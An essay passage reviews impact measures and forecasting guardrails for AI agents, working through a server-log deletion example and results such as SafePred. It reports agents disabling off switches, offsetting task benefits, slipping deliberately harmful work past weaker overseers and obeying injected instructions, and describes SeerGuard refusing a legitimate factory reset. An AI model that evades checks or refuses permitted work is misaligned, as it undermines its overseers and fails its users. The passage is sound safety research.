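3. The user can't exclude the bad ones beforehand, because plans that people would find horrible don't occur to them.
4. What makes an outcome bad is a long list of separate values that don't reduce to one, such as happiness. The son cares whether his mother survives, whether she is burned, whether the rescue traumatises her and whether the family dog dies in the process.
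5. Nobody can tell in advance which of these values a particular case will involve.
6. So only a judge with all of the user's values can sort the outcomes reliably. In Yudkowsky's words, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

With pre-action assessment, the third premise no longer applies, because the AI describes the explosion and the user can say no without having to imagine it first. But the fourth and fifth premises still apply, because the AI has to decide which few of the countless differences between outcomes to describe.

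The conclusion is too strong for an AI that only reports consequences. Yudkowsky's device acts on its own ranking of outcomes, so any mistake in the ranking can kill someone. The reporting AI only has to suspect that the user would mind losing the dog, not decide how much the dog's life is worth compared with the mother's burns. Its understanding of human values can be much rougher, but it has to cover just as many of them, because the user can't object to something the report leaves out.

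In a note added to the essay in May 2024, Yudkowsky wrote that it was about how complicated a thing you would have to get a superintelligence to want. He rejected the common reading that AI would never understand what humans care about, and said he had never doubted that a superintelligence could predict or understand human values. If he is right about that, a powerful enough AI would know what belongs in the report, but it might still leave it out.

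### Do language models already know what matters?

Language models learn from text in which people mostly write about what bothers them. An account of a botched deletion will describe the lost records and the furious customer but not the folder's timestamp. A model trained on millions of such accounts should therefore tend to mention lost records first when asked what could go wrong. This would avoid R2D1's problem, because the model starts with effects that are likely to be relevant and never lists the rest.

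Matthew Barnett made the fullest case for this in 2023, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He argued that GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person. He also thought it important that people could get these judgements from the model in plain text by asking, since they can't use knowledge hidden inside a machine to control it. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about good outcomes, but a readable judgement about as good as an ordinary person's would still be very useful for choosing what to report.

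An AI that can describe a safe action may still be unable to carry it out safely. *Is hidden complexity of wishes problem solved*, a forum post from January 2025, observes that language models can explain how to save a grandmother from a burning house without proposing anything monstrous, but that nobody had a robot that could perform the rescue as safely as a human firefighter. The question also mentions the grandmother, whereas an agent that tells a second agent to "put out the fire" may not mention that she is inside.

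*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to this skill, which it calls moral sensitivity, the ability to pick out the morally relevant features of a situation. The researchers ran two experiments with six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the first, the models and 22 members of the public answered 12 short moral dilemmas from published collections. The researchers picked the best human answer to each dilemma, and 590 other people from the survey site Prolific then compared the human and model answers in pairs.

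These judges rated four of the six models better than the human answers at picking out what mattered, and none significantly worse. Even the highest score, GPT-4o's, corresponds to winning only about 58% of comparisons with the human answer.

These dilemmas contained little except the relevant facts. For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues wrote new scenarios that hid the relevant facts among irrelevant details, and several models did significantly worse than people. A disk-clearing agent could have the same problem, because it sees thousands of file names and perhaps one line about record-keeping.

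All six models are now well out of date, and a newer test gives a more hopeful result. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026) tested eight more recent models on 1,000 short cases, with and without added clutter (an unrelated story, irrelevant details or an old chat). A program compared the meaning of the features each model listed with and without the clutter. The clutter often changed how many features a model listed, but their content stayed much the same.

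This test measures consistency, so a model that overlooked the same important fact both times would pass. The researchers rely on earlier comparisons with people to show that models do well on clean cases. The cases also state the relevant facts somewhere in the text, whereas the server's disk may contain no mention of an audit. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate moral reasoning in AI, notes that no general method exists for identifying the relevant features of a new situation, so tests can cover only the features their designers thought of. The evidence supports trusting current models more to recognise an important fact they are given than to find one themselves.

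Which consequences matter also depends on whose values the AI uses. An employee with something to hide might welcome the loss of the login records. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models can answer from several incompatible moral standpoints and lack a stable one of their own. That is a weakness in a judge, but it could help an agent look for side effects, because the agent can consider the deletion as the auditor would and then as the user would.

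### How many warnings can people check?

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued with Yudkowsky about this in the comments on *Low impact*. The names are missing from surviving copies of the thread, but a later discussion refers to Christiano's argument there, and the person replying offers to edit the page, which fits Yudkowsky.

The article expressed the hope that an AI could learn to have few side effects of any kind, because teaching it which effects are bad looked much harder. Christiano thought this overstated the difficulty. The AI could predict whether a person, if asked, would call a change problematic, and avoid the change if so, without anyone having to list forbidden changes. When it couldn't predict well, it would be unsure about many changes and could treat them all with caution.

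He added that such an AI could still use size as a clue. If 1% of big changes are important, an AI that recognises a big change can at least give it a 1% chance of being important. It should then do no worse than an AI that flags changes by size alone, and it can improve as it learns more.

Yudkowsky replied that people can check only a limited number of consequences. He imagined ten checkers, each able to do 4 detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day without getting sloppy, for a total of 440 checks a day. If the AI has identified the catastrophe but ranks it 1,000th on its list of possible problems, the team won't reach it on the first day.

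With no new warnings, a quick check would reach item 1,000 on the third day. If only a detailed check would expose the danger, finding it would take 25 days. Clearing 1,000 items in one day would take 23 checkers using both kinds of check, or 250 if every item needed a detailed one. If the AI keeps adding items that look more urgent, nobody will ever reach item 1,000, and the AI must either wait indefinitely or act on something no one has checked.

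Yudkowsky made up these figures as an illustration, and the result depends almost entirely on the ranking. With Christiano's 1% and a list of 1,000 big changes, ten of them important, the team will reach about four of the ten on the first day if the AI can't tell which ones are important. If the AI can put all ten in the top 40, the team will check every one in detail that day. Christiano's guarantee of doing no worse than ranking by size is not enough by itself, because the AI needs to know a good deal about what people care about.

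Yudkowsky doubted that a limited AI would know enough to separate disasters from false alarms. He also feared that a learned concept of "problematic" would fail in some odd case once the AI had new options, much as a pattern of static can fool an image classifier. Christiano had raised a similar concern about a smarter agent whose plans were partly optimised to look harmless. Language models have since made Christiano's approach look much more practical for ordinary commands, because they can recognise login records as important without a hand-written list. They haven't resolved the concern about plans chosen to get past the check.

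### Ten consequences of deleting the logs

Suppose the agent deletes the 40 gigabytes of old logs, and all of these things follow:

1. The disk goes from 95% full to about 70%.
2. The file system marks some ten million small blocks as free.
3. The log folder's timestamp changes.
4. The nightly virus scan finishes a few minutes sooner.
5. The disk uses a little electricity.
6. The low-space alarm stops, and an engineer's phone goes quiet.
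7. A chart of logins now begins 30 days ago.
8. A stalled mail program restarts and sends a week of invoices again.
9. The auditors can no longer find out who logged in last March.
10. A support engineer looking into an old fault finds only a month of records.

Ranking consequences by size puts the ten million blocks near the top. It can't single out the loss of the audit evidence, because that loss is the same 40 gigabytes described by what people use them for.

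A rule about permanence works better if it covers only information with no other copy. The narrower rule flags the logs even if the agent doesn't know of any audit. But it also flags every unique scratch file, and a user who has forgotten the audit may read "no other copy exists" and approve the deletion anyway. A checklist would also work if somebody had thought to include login records. In the trials by Kaya and colleagues, a check for legal holds would have been enough, because the database labelled the protected records.

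By Christiano's test, whether a person would call the change a problem, the agent should report the audit and the invoices, and perhaps the support engineer's missing records. To apply the test without listing every consequence, the agent can ask who uses each thing it is about to change, and for what. For login records, a language model's general knowledge suggests security staff and auditors, so the agent can search the company calendar and the record-keeping policy for "audit". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a search engine can quickly find every page mentioning both bananas and mandolins, and that the mystery is how a machine would know to look those up. Here the model's general knowledge suggests the search term, and the agent uses it to find the audit's date.

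If the agent asks only who uses the logs, it will miss the duplicate invoices, because the mail program doesn't use the logs. It also has to ask what on the server has been waiting for disk space.

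## How do impact measures limit side effects without asking anyone?

An impact measure penalizes an agent for changing the world, whatever the change is, so the agent looks for a way to do its job that disturbs little else. It doesn't have to work out who reads old logs, for example. Researchers devised the main measures in the late 2010s for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. If a robot earns reward only for carrying a box across a room, it has no reason to avoid a vase in its path. The designer can't write a separate penalty for everything the robot might break, so an impact measure uses one general penalty instead.

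### The formula

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave the general form. At each step the agent receives

reward = r(s, a) − β × d(x; b)

- s is the state of the world before the action, and a is the action.
- r(s, a) is the reward for the task, for instance 1 point for bringing the disk below 80%.
- x is the state of the world after the action.
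- b is the baseline, the state with which the agent compares x.
- d(x; b) is the deviation, a number for how much x differs from b.
- β is the weight, which sets how many points of reward one point of deviation costs.

Nobody has to tell the agent which effects are side effects, because the weight on the penalty separates effects that are easy to avoid from those the task requires. Walking around a vase takes a robot a second or two, so even a modest penalty for breaking it makes the detour worthwhile. A robot making an omelette has to break eggs, and the reward for the omelette should outweigh the penalty.

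### Compared with what?

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. It works well if only the agent changes the world. Krakovna and colleagues illustrated the problem that arises otherwise with a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant, where a dish travels towards a hungry customer who will eat it. Eating the dish is irreversible, so an agent that loses points for any irreversible change takes it off the belt. Stopping other people or nature from changing the world in this way is called *interference*. If a nightly job on the server clears out temporary files, an agent using this baseline has a reason to switch the job off.

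The *inaction baseline* is the world as it would be by now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to take it. But this baseline causes a different problem. Suppose the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. In the inaction world the vase is broken, so the agent loses points for as long as the real vase stays whole. The agent therefore collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

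*Offsetting* is when the agent undoes the benefits of the task to return to the baseline. On the server, it would compress the logs, collect its reward when disk usage fell below 80%, and then unpack the logs. *Low impact* gives a grimmer example, in which an AI cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the annual number of deaths unchanged.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the *stepwise inaction baseline* to prevent this. At every step, the agent compares the result of its action with the result of doing nothing for that step only. It is penalized once for rescuing the vase, and from then on the baseline includes the intact vase.

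Comparing states immediately after an action would miss delayed effects. One step after an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole, and by the time it hits the ground, it would break whatever the agent did next. So the agent uses a world model to predict what would follow from acting and from doing nothing, assuming it takes no further action in either case, and compares the two futures. That assumption can make the penalty too large. An agent that pauses a database for a minute to copy it would be penalized as if the database stayed off for good.

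Sometimes people want an agent to offset the effects of its own actions. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that opens the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door behind it. Once the agent is outside, the vase would break by default, so the agent has no reason to go back and close the door. The ordinary inaction baseline does give it a reason, because it compares the outcome with a world in which the agent never opened the door.

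Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommended returning to the ordinary inaction baseline and letting the task reward protect the benefits of the task. The designer would reward the agent for as long as the rescued vase stays whole, not just for lifting it. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) objected in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that an agent with a continuing reward has a reason to avoid being switched off. They considered offsetting to be an unsolved problem.

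Inaction can also be a terrible baseline. A car on a winding road crashes if its driver does nothing, so an agent judged against that outcome isn't penalized for spilling coffee on the seats. An expert could write a safe default for each job, such as following the road, but that takes work and isn't always possible. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) mentions Kosoy's idea, from a 2021 blog post, of comparing the agent with one that always hands the decision to a human. Kosoy used this comparison to judge how well an agent performs, but it would also make a more sensible baseline for the car.

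### Measuring how much has changed

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) proposes describing the world by millions or even billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotation of Jupiter's moon Io and closing numbers from the Shanghai stock exchange. The AI would forecast the probability of each combination of values if someone switches it on and if nobody does. The penalty is the largest gap between the two probabilities for any combination. None of these quantities matters much in itself, but Armstrong and Levinstein hoped that an AI couldn't take over the world without disturbing some of them.

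An impact measure that uses probabilities doesn't penalize the AI for accidents that nobody could foresee. Suppose the AI serves a fickle voter apricots instead of biscuits, and this swings a very close election. The effect is large, but the AI couldn't have predicted how the breakfast would affect the vote, so its forecast of the result is almost the same with and without the apricots.

The measures that researchers went on to test look at what the agent can still do afterwards. *Relative reachability*, from Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 work, is the average loss in how easily the agent can reach each possible state of the world:

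d(x; b) = (1/N) × Σ max(R(b; y) − R(x; y), 0)

Here N is the number of possible states, and the sum runs over every state y. R(x; y) is how easily the agent can get from x to y. In a world without chance, it equals γⁿ, where n is the number of steps on the quickest route and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. If no route exists, it is 0. The "max" means that the agent is penalized when a state becomes harder to reach but gets no credit when one becomes easier to reach. Earlier methods only checked whether the agent could return to its starting state, so they gave the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

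Turner and colleagues' *attainable utility preservation* uses a set of extra goals in place of states. In the form comparable with relative reachability, its deviation is

d(x; b) = (1/K) × Σ |V(b) − V(x)|

where K is the number of extra goals, the sum runs over those goals, and V(x) is the most reward the agent could earn on a given goal starting from x. Turner and colleagues also divided the total by how well the agent could do on all the goals after doing nothing, so that the units wouldn't matter.

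The vertical bars mean that the penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. If an agent that is about to be shut down disables its off switch, it keeps abilities that it would otherwise have lost. That counts as a gain, so a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage it.

Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 *future-task* method gives the agent a bonus for leaving the world in a state where it can still do later jobs. Each job is to reach some state, and the agent doesn't know which job it will get. For each job, the method scores how easily the agent could do it from x and from b, and counts the lower score. Without that cap, the agent would have a reason to take the sushi, since some later jobs involve sushi.

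### The server example by hand

Suppose the server can be in three states:

- *Full*: the disk is nearly full and the logs are on it.
- *Archived*: the disk has room and the logs are in cheaper storage.
- *Deleted*: the disk has room and the logs are gone for good.

The agent can move from Full to Archived or Deleted in one step, and from Archived to Full or Deleted in one step. It can't leave Deleted. Let γ be 0.9, and let the baseline be Full, since the server will be in that state if the agent does nothing.

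From Full, the reachability of Full, Archived and Deleted is 1, 0.9 and 0.9. From Archived it is 0.9, 1 and 0.9, and from Deleted it is 0, 0 and 1. The relative reachability penalties are then:

- deleting: (1 + 0.9 + 0) / 3 = 0.63
- archiving: (0.1 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 0.03
- doing nothing: 0

The future-task method gives average bonuses of 0.30, 0.90 and 0.93, which differ by the same amounts. Krakovna and colleagues proved that the two methods create the same incentives whenever outcomes don't depend on chance.

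For attainable utility, take two extra goals, each worth 1 point and losing a tenth of its value for every step of preparation. One is to produce last March's login records, and the other is to store a new 30-gigabyte file. If the agent does nothing, it can earn 1 on the records and 0.9 on the file, because it would have to make room first. After archiving it can earn 0.9 and 1, and after deleting 0 and 1. The penalties are:

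- deleting: (1 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.55
- archiving: (0.1 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.10
- doing nothing: 0

Say that deleting earns 1 point for the task, and archiving earns 0.9 because it takes longer. With a weight of 1, the totals are:

| Option | Task reward | Total with relative reachability | Total with attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 1.0 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Archive | 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

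Under both measures, the agent chooses archiving, although it has no information about the audit. The weight doesn't need to be exact here. With relative reachability, the agent archives at any weight between about 0.17 and 27. At lower weights it deletes, and at higher weights it does nothing. With attainable utility, the range is about 0.22 to 9. It is narrower partly because half of the penalty for archiving comes from freeing disk space, which is what the user asked for.

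The result depends on how the designer set up the problem. If the only extra goal were storing a new file, deleting and archiving would both get a penalty of 0.10, and the agent would delete. Relative reachability doesn't use a list of goals, but it still depends on how the designer defines the states. If the states recorded only how full the disk was, Archived and Deleted would be the same state.

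### Tests in small game worlds, 2019 and 2020

The classic experiments are dated, but they are still the clearest evidence of what each choice in the formula does. Their agents learned simple games from scratch. Most of the games were gridworlds, which are small boards of squares that an agent moves around one step at a time.

In a 2019 revision of their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baselines and deviation measures on three boards, running each combination 20 times. A score of 1 meant the behaviour they wanted, and 0 meant the bad behaviour that the board was built to expose. Impact measures with a badly chosen baseline did worse than no impact measure. On the sushi board, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8, while relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0 with the starting-state baseline. On the vase board, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98,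 while discounted relative reachability scored 0 with the inaction baseline.

On the third board, the quickest route to the goal pushed a box into a corner, where it was stuck for good. The agent with no penalty scored 0, while agents using either measure scored close to 1 with every baseline. Only the stepwise baseline let both measures do well on all three boards. The researchers picked the best weight for each combination using the hidden score, which took side effects into account and wouldn't be available to someone running a real server.

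In 2019, Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility on five boards, using 30 randomly generated extra goals. The full version passed all five. It left the box recoverable, didn't bump into a person, left the off switch alone, didn't put the rescued vase back, and didn't block a pallet on its way to someone. Relative reachability failed the off-switch and vase boards in these tests. A version of attainable utility that compared only the next step also disabled the off switch, because the benefit of doing so came later. The full version had a perfect world model and looked nine steps ahead.

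Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 experiments included a puzzle in which three boxes stood between an agent and three coins. An agent with no penalty got all three boxes stuck. An agent with a bonus for being able to return to the start did the same, because it had already lost the bonus by collecting a coin, which is irreversible. An agent using a learned approximation of the future-task method caused about one side effect per game. The exact method ran out of memory on this puzzle, which suggests it would be hard to use on an office server.

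*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a much bigger test, built on Conway's Game of Life, where each cell on a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent earns points for building or clearing patterns of cells, but nothing for the fragile green patterns nearby. Its side-effect score measures how far those green patterns end up from where they would have been without the agent.

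Wainwright and Eckersley first tried a simple penalty for every cell that differed from the starting state. It worked poorly on boards with "spawners", which keep producing new cells at random. As in the sushi problem, but on a larger scale, an agent facing an area of spawners would destroy them to stop them from changing the board.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) then tried attainable utility on four SafeLife tasks. The game has billions of states, so they used a single extra goal, produced by a small neural network that compressed views of the board into one number. They compared the agent with one trained normally, without the penalty.

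| Task | Side effects, compared with ordinary training | Reward, compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | higher |
| Clear patterns | about 75% | about the same |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns, with spawners | 39% | 111% |

Surprisingly, one arbitrary goal helped, and it even raised the reward on two tasks. The main comparison tested agents on the boards they had trained on. In a follow-up on the first task, the researchers gave the agent a new board every game. Side effects increased but stayed below those of ordinary training. When the researchers raised the penalty's weight far enough, the agent stopped moving.

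### What followed in 2025 and 2026

*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviewed the field two years after Lindner and colleagues' critique and still found low impact hard to define formally. Since then, researchers have mostly borrowed parts of the older measures. In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), an agent imagines the results of an action before taking it, compares them with the stepwise inaction baseline, and is penalized only for making things worse. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes POLAR, which guards language-model agents by blocking actions that are hard to reverse.

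Overman and Bayati (2026) built more directly on attainable utility in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. Nobody can calculate how well a language-model agent could do on 30 random goals, so they replaced the goals with other models acting as overseers. Each overseer scores the proposed action and a cautious baseline action, such as doing nothing. The penalty is the difference between the two scores, summed over all the overseers.

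They also replaced the fixed weight with one that changes as the agent works:

new weight = old weight + η × (loss − target)

The loss measures the harm the last action did, the target is the average loss the designer will accept, and η is the step size. With a step size of 0.1 and a target of 0.10, a harmless action lowers the weight by 0.01, and a violation with a loss of 1 raises it by 0.09. Nine harmless actions therefore offset one violation, and the violation rate settles at about one in ten actions.

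Overman and Bayati tested this on text adventure games in which each choice can involve lying, stealing or hurting someone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five overseers running the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 each watched for one kind of wrongdoing. In one game, over ten runs of 100 steps, the player on its own had a violation rate of 21.5% and an average reward of 54. With a target violation rate of 15%, the actual rate was 12.7% and the reward was 55.5. With a target of 5%, the rate was 6.2% and the reward fell to 39.5.

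This method suits frequent, minor harms. The weight started at zero in these games, and it rises only after somebody notices that something has gone wrong. On a company's server, the agent might have to delete a database before it became cautious about deleting them. Overman and Bayati say the method is a poor fit for very rare catastrophes.

### Whose values does the measure use?

Impact measures can favor the more harmful option when designers don't decide which effects people care about, though they appeal to designers because they seem to avoid that decision. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. It chooses a reaction that produces a little waste, most of it toxic, over one that produces more waste, all of it harmless, such as oxygen. Changing the penalty's weight doesn't help, because raising it eventually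 makes the AI shut down the plant, and lowering it doesn't change which reaction the AI chooses.

The penalty also discourages good side effects. If the AI found a free way to capture carbon dioxide while making its product, it would lose points for using it.

Turner and colleagues answer that random goals can stand in for human values. Breaking a machine makes it harder to do nearly anything with the factory, so a measure built on arbitrary goals will usually register the loss. In one set of their gridworld tests, five random goals were enough. But this works best for damage that reduces what the agent can do. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that attainable utility and the future-task method protect the agent's own options, which aren't always the options of the people it affects.

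If the agent emails the login records to a stranger, it can still do everything it could do before, so attainable utility will hardly change. Relative reachability would register the leak only if the model's states include what the stranger knows.

Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving some states more weight than others and learning the weights from people. That would help with the chemical plant, but the designer would then need human judgements after all. Overman and Bayati's overseers need them too, since each looks for a particular kind of wrong. These judgements may still be easier to supply than a complete account of what matters, because they can be rough. The penalty on everything else gives some protection where they are wrong.

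### Commands that need large effects

Sometimes a large effect is the purpose of the command. Armstrong and Levinstein imagined asking an AI to aim a laser at an asteroid on course for Earth. Saving the planet is an enormous change from the baseline, so a low-impact AI won't do it.

A designer could lower the weight until the AI acts, but this also lowers the penalty on every other large change. Armstrong and Levinstein warned that a designer might lower the weight a million times while the AI does nothing, only for the AI to behave dangerously after the very next reduction. The server example has a wide range of safe weights, but we know that only because we worked out every option in advance.

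Their own solution uses two AIs, Alice and Bob. Alice calculates the laser's horizontal aim and Bob its vertical aim, and each must have a low impact, measured as if the other were switched off. If Bob is off, Alice's number can't be used to hit the asteroid, so giving the correct one changes very little, and the same is true of Bob's number if Alice is off. People then combine the two numbers to aim the laser and hit the asteroid. The method fails if the AIs can see each other working, and few jobs can be split this way.

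It is simpler to exempt the intended result from the penalty. If a company tells an agent to email a safety recall to 40,000 customers, the designer can exempt the email and still penalize the agent for anything else it changes. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed a similar exemption for an AI's messages, but noted that it doesn't make the messages themselves safe. The penalty wouldn't stop the agent from naming the wrong product in the recall email.

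### Changes the measure misses

An agent searching for high-scoring plans can exploit any gap in the formula. *Low impact* describes two AIs with the same task, each ready to take over if the other stops. Each reasons that if it did nothing, the other would do the work anyway, so it counts its own impact as almost zero, however large their combined effect.

An impact measure can also stop working as the AI learns more. An AI with a crude picture of the world predicts that most of its actions will change very little. Once it understands that every movement disturbs the air and eventually the weather, it may give every action the maximum penalty. The penalty would then have no influence on which action it chooses, so an AI that was careful in testing might become reckless later.

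Armstrong and Levinstein's probabilities are a partial answer, because disturbances that nobody can predict hardly change the forecast. They also argued that adding more quantities makes cheating harder, since a harmful plan has to leave all of them undisturbed. But they admitted that people tend to stop patching an idea "when we can no longer think of reasons it is unsafe", which may be well before it is safe.

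There is now a little evidence about agents more capable than their overseers. In a coding test, Overman and Bayati found that weaker models could limit how often a stronger agent's deliberately harmful work got through, though the agent finished fewer tasks. This is encouraging for agents slightly more capable than the models checking them, but it is much weaker evidence about a system that can invent kinds of harm its designers have never thought of.

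### Penalty or report?

An impact measure needs a forecast as much as pre-action assessment does. The 0.63 penalty for deleting the logs depends on the agent knowing that no other copy exists. The PocketOS agent, which thought it was deleting only test data, would have calculated a small penalty and gone ahead.

An impact measure replaces the report and the person's judgement with a number. A report gives someone else a chance to notice a bad forecast, because a user who reads "this deletes the test volume" may know what else is on it. With a penalty, nobody sees the mistake before the agent acts.

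On the other hand, the penalty can prevent harm that neither the agent nor the user has thought of. For example, it leads the agent to archive the logs even if everyone has forgotten the audit. The penalty also applies to every command in a long job without making anyone wait, and it works as well when the user is tired or has something to hide.

A report to the user works better than an impact penalty when the size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. One wrong digit in a bank account number barely changes the payroll file, but someone doesn't get paid. Deleting a folder of scratch files that can't be recreated would get the same 0.63 penalty as deleting the login records, but a user can quickly say that nobody wants the scratch files. The user can also approve a recall notice to 40,000 customers and spot the wrong product name in it. If a nightly job is about to delete the login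 records anyway, an agent using the inaction baseline has no reason to save them. A user who read about the job in a report would probably stop it.

The penalty also handles the duplicate invoices poorly. The mail program sends them once the disk has room again, whether the agent archives the logs or deletes them. They therefore add the same amount to both penalties, which can't change which of the two actions the agent prefers. A large enough amount would only make it do nothing. A user who knew about the invoices could clear the mail program's queue first and then let the agent archive the logs.

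The two methods can work together. *Low impact* suggests using the measure to sort a plan's effects by size and showing the operators the large ones, and Lindner and colleagues would treat a high penalty as a sign that the agent should ask its designer. With a threshold of 0.5, the agent would stop and report before deleting the logs, but it would archive them without reporting it. The mail program would then restart, and the customers would get their invoices twice.

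## Do forecasts make today's AI agents safer?

Forecasts have made some AI agents safer in tests, though often by less than the first results suggested, and sometimes the agents then completed less of their work. A forecast can prevent harm only if something acts on it, and that step caused problems in an early experiment with small wheeled robots.

### A robot that simulated its own moves

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gave a robot a "consequence engine" that simulated the robot itself, the other robots and the arena. Every half second, the engine simulated about 30 possible moves, each ten seconds into the future, and scored the danger to everyone involved. In their worked example, 0 meant safe, 4 meant a low-speed collision and 10 meant falling into a hole. If the robot's choice made no difference to anyone else, it picked a move that was safe for itself.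 Otherwise it picked the move that left the other party in the least danger, even if that meant a collision.

The hole existed only in software, and a second robot that couldn't detect it stood in for a human. Each time the second robot headed for the hole, the first one drove across its path and made it swerve away.

The researchers then added a second "human", so that two robots headed for the hole at once. Over 33 runs, the rescuer saved one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. In a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield (2014) blamed the 14 failures on dithering. The rescuer started towards one robot, detected the danger to the other, turned round and reached neither, although it had time to save one.

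The forecasts in those runs were correct, since both robots were about to fall in. But the rescuer chose its action again every half second, and its rule did not favour finishing a rescue it had started. It also had an easier job than an agent on a company server, because its designers gave it the hole's location and a tracking system gave it everyone's position.

### How a predictive guardrail works

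*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a predictive guardrail for agents that operate a computer, applies the same idea to clicks and commands. The paper uses the same example of cleared logs and a later audit.

SafePred places a second language model, acting as the world model, between the agent and the computer. Each time the agent proposes an action, the following happens:

1. **Inputs.** The world model receives a text description of the screen, the proposed action, the user's task, the agent's current plan, up to seven recent steps and a list of written safety policies.
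2. **Short-term forecast.** It predicts what the action will change on the screen, such as a window opening or a file disappearing.
3. **Long-term forecast.** It predicts whether the action will help the task along, put an obstacle in its way or do something irreversible.
4. **Policy check.** It lists the policies that these results would break, and explains why.
5. **Threshold.** A fixed rule turns the list into a risk score. If the score is no higher than the threshold, the action goes ahead.
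6. **Revision.** If the score is too high, the world model explains the problem to the agent and suggests a safer approach. The agent updates its plan and proposes another action, which goes through the same check. This can repeat up to a set number of times.

The world model's long-term forecast is only a general description of where the action is likely to lead. Chen and colleagues decided against simulating many screens in a row, because errors build up from one imagined screen to the next and an attacker can change the real screen at any point.

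In one case, an agent was about to put a placeholder password into a command that needed administrator rights. The world model predicted that the password could end up in logs or shared code. After reading this prediction, the agent stopped at the password prompt and waited for a person to type it.

SafePred relies on written policies, rather than the user's judgment, to determine whether a forecast outcome is harmful, and it gives the explanation to the agent. It would probably stop the agent from deleting the server's logs if a policy protected audit records. Without such a policy, the world model could correctly predict that the logs would be gone and still give the deletion a low score. Chen and colleagues found that vague policies caused similar mistakes even when the forecast was fine.

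### SafePred's own results

Chen and colleagues used two sets of tasks, OS-Harm and WASP. OS-Harm covers office programs, email and coding. In some of its tasks, an attacker has planted instructions on the screen (prompt injection), and in others the agent can do harm through its own bad judgement. WASP consists of web tasks with prompt injections. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and the world model was Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

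| Protection | OS-Harm: obeyed policies | OS-Harm: finished task | WASP: obeyed policies | WASP: finished task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 22% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| General safety reminder | 95% | 16% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| HarmonyGuard, which checks actions without forecasting | 93% | 24% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99% | 35% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

SafePred came first on all four measures. But on OS-Harm, it improved safety by 12 points, while a reminder in the agent's instructions improved it by 8. On WASP, SafePred improved safety by 43 points and HarmonyGuard by 38. SafePred stands out more for how much work the agent finished. With SafePred, the agent used 86% more tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes, which determine the bill) and took about three times as long as the unguarded agent.

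SafePred was built to prevent delayed harm, but the evidence that it does so is thin. Chen and colleagues classed 44 of the 100 OS-Harm tasks as long-term risks, and the unguarded agent broke a policy in only three of them. With SafePred, it broke none. The safety reminder also prevented all three violations, but the agent then finished only one task.

Their paper also reports that SafePred completed 35% of these 44 tasks, but no whole number of tasks out of 44 comes to 35%. That figure is its rate for all 100 tasks. Subtracting the tasks it completed among the other 56 leaves 11 of the 44, or 25%, compared with 10 for the agent on its own.

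### Three other designs

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the effects of an action in numbers instead of words. It compresses everything the agent has done so far into a fixed-size set of numbers, and a small network predicts how the next action would change them. From this it estimates the risk of immediate harm and the risk that harm is building up over several steps, as when an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a shared folder and then creates a public link. It then lets the action pass, holds it or blocks it. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds, whereas SafePred took 7 to 19 seconds in the same tests. However, DreamGuard gives users no description of the consequences to read.

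*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trains one model both to forecast and to judge. It rewards a forecast for matching what happened next and for leading to the right verdict. When the researchers rewarded accuracy alone, the share of harmful outcomes rose from 7.5% to 19.5% on one test, and the share of harmless tasks the agent completed fell from 68% to 35% on another. A model trained that way can make true but irrelevant predictions, like Dennett's robot R1D1.

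SeerGuard protects agents that operate a phone (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). It first screens the user's instruction, then predicts in words what the next screen will show after each proposed tap. If either check finds a danger, it refuses and ends the job, with no chance to revise. For example, Yu and colleagues want it to refuse "Factory reset my phone" at once, even though someone selling a phone should ask for that. A user who saw the forecast could confirm or cancel the reset with one tap.

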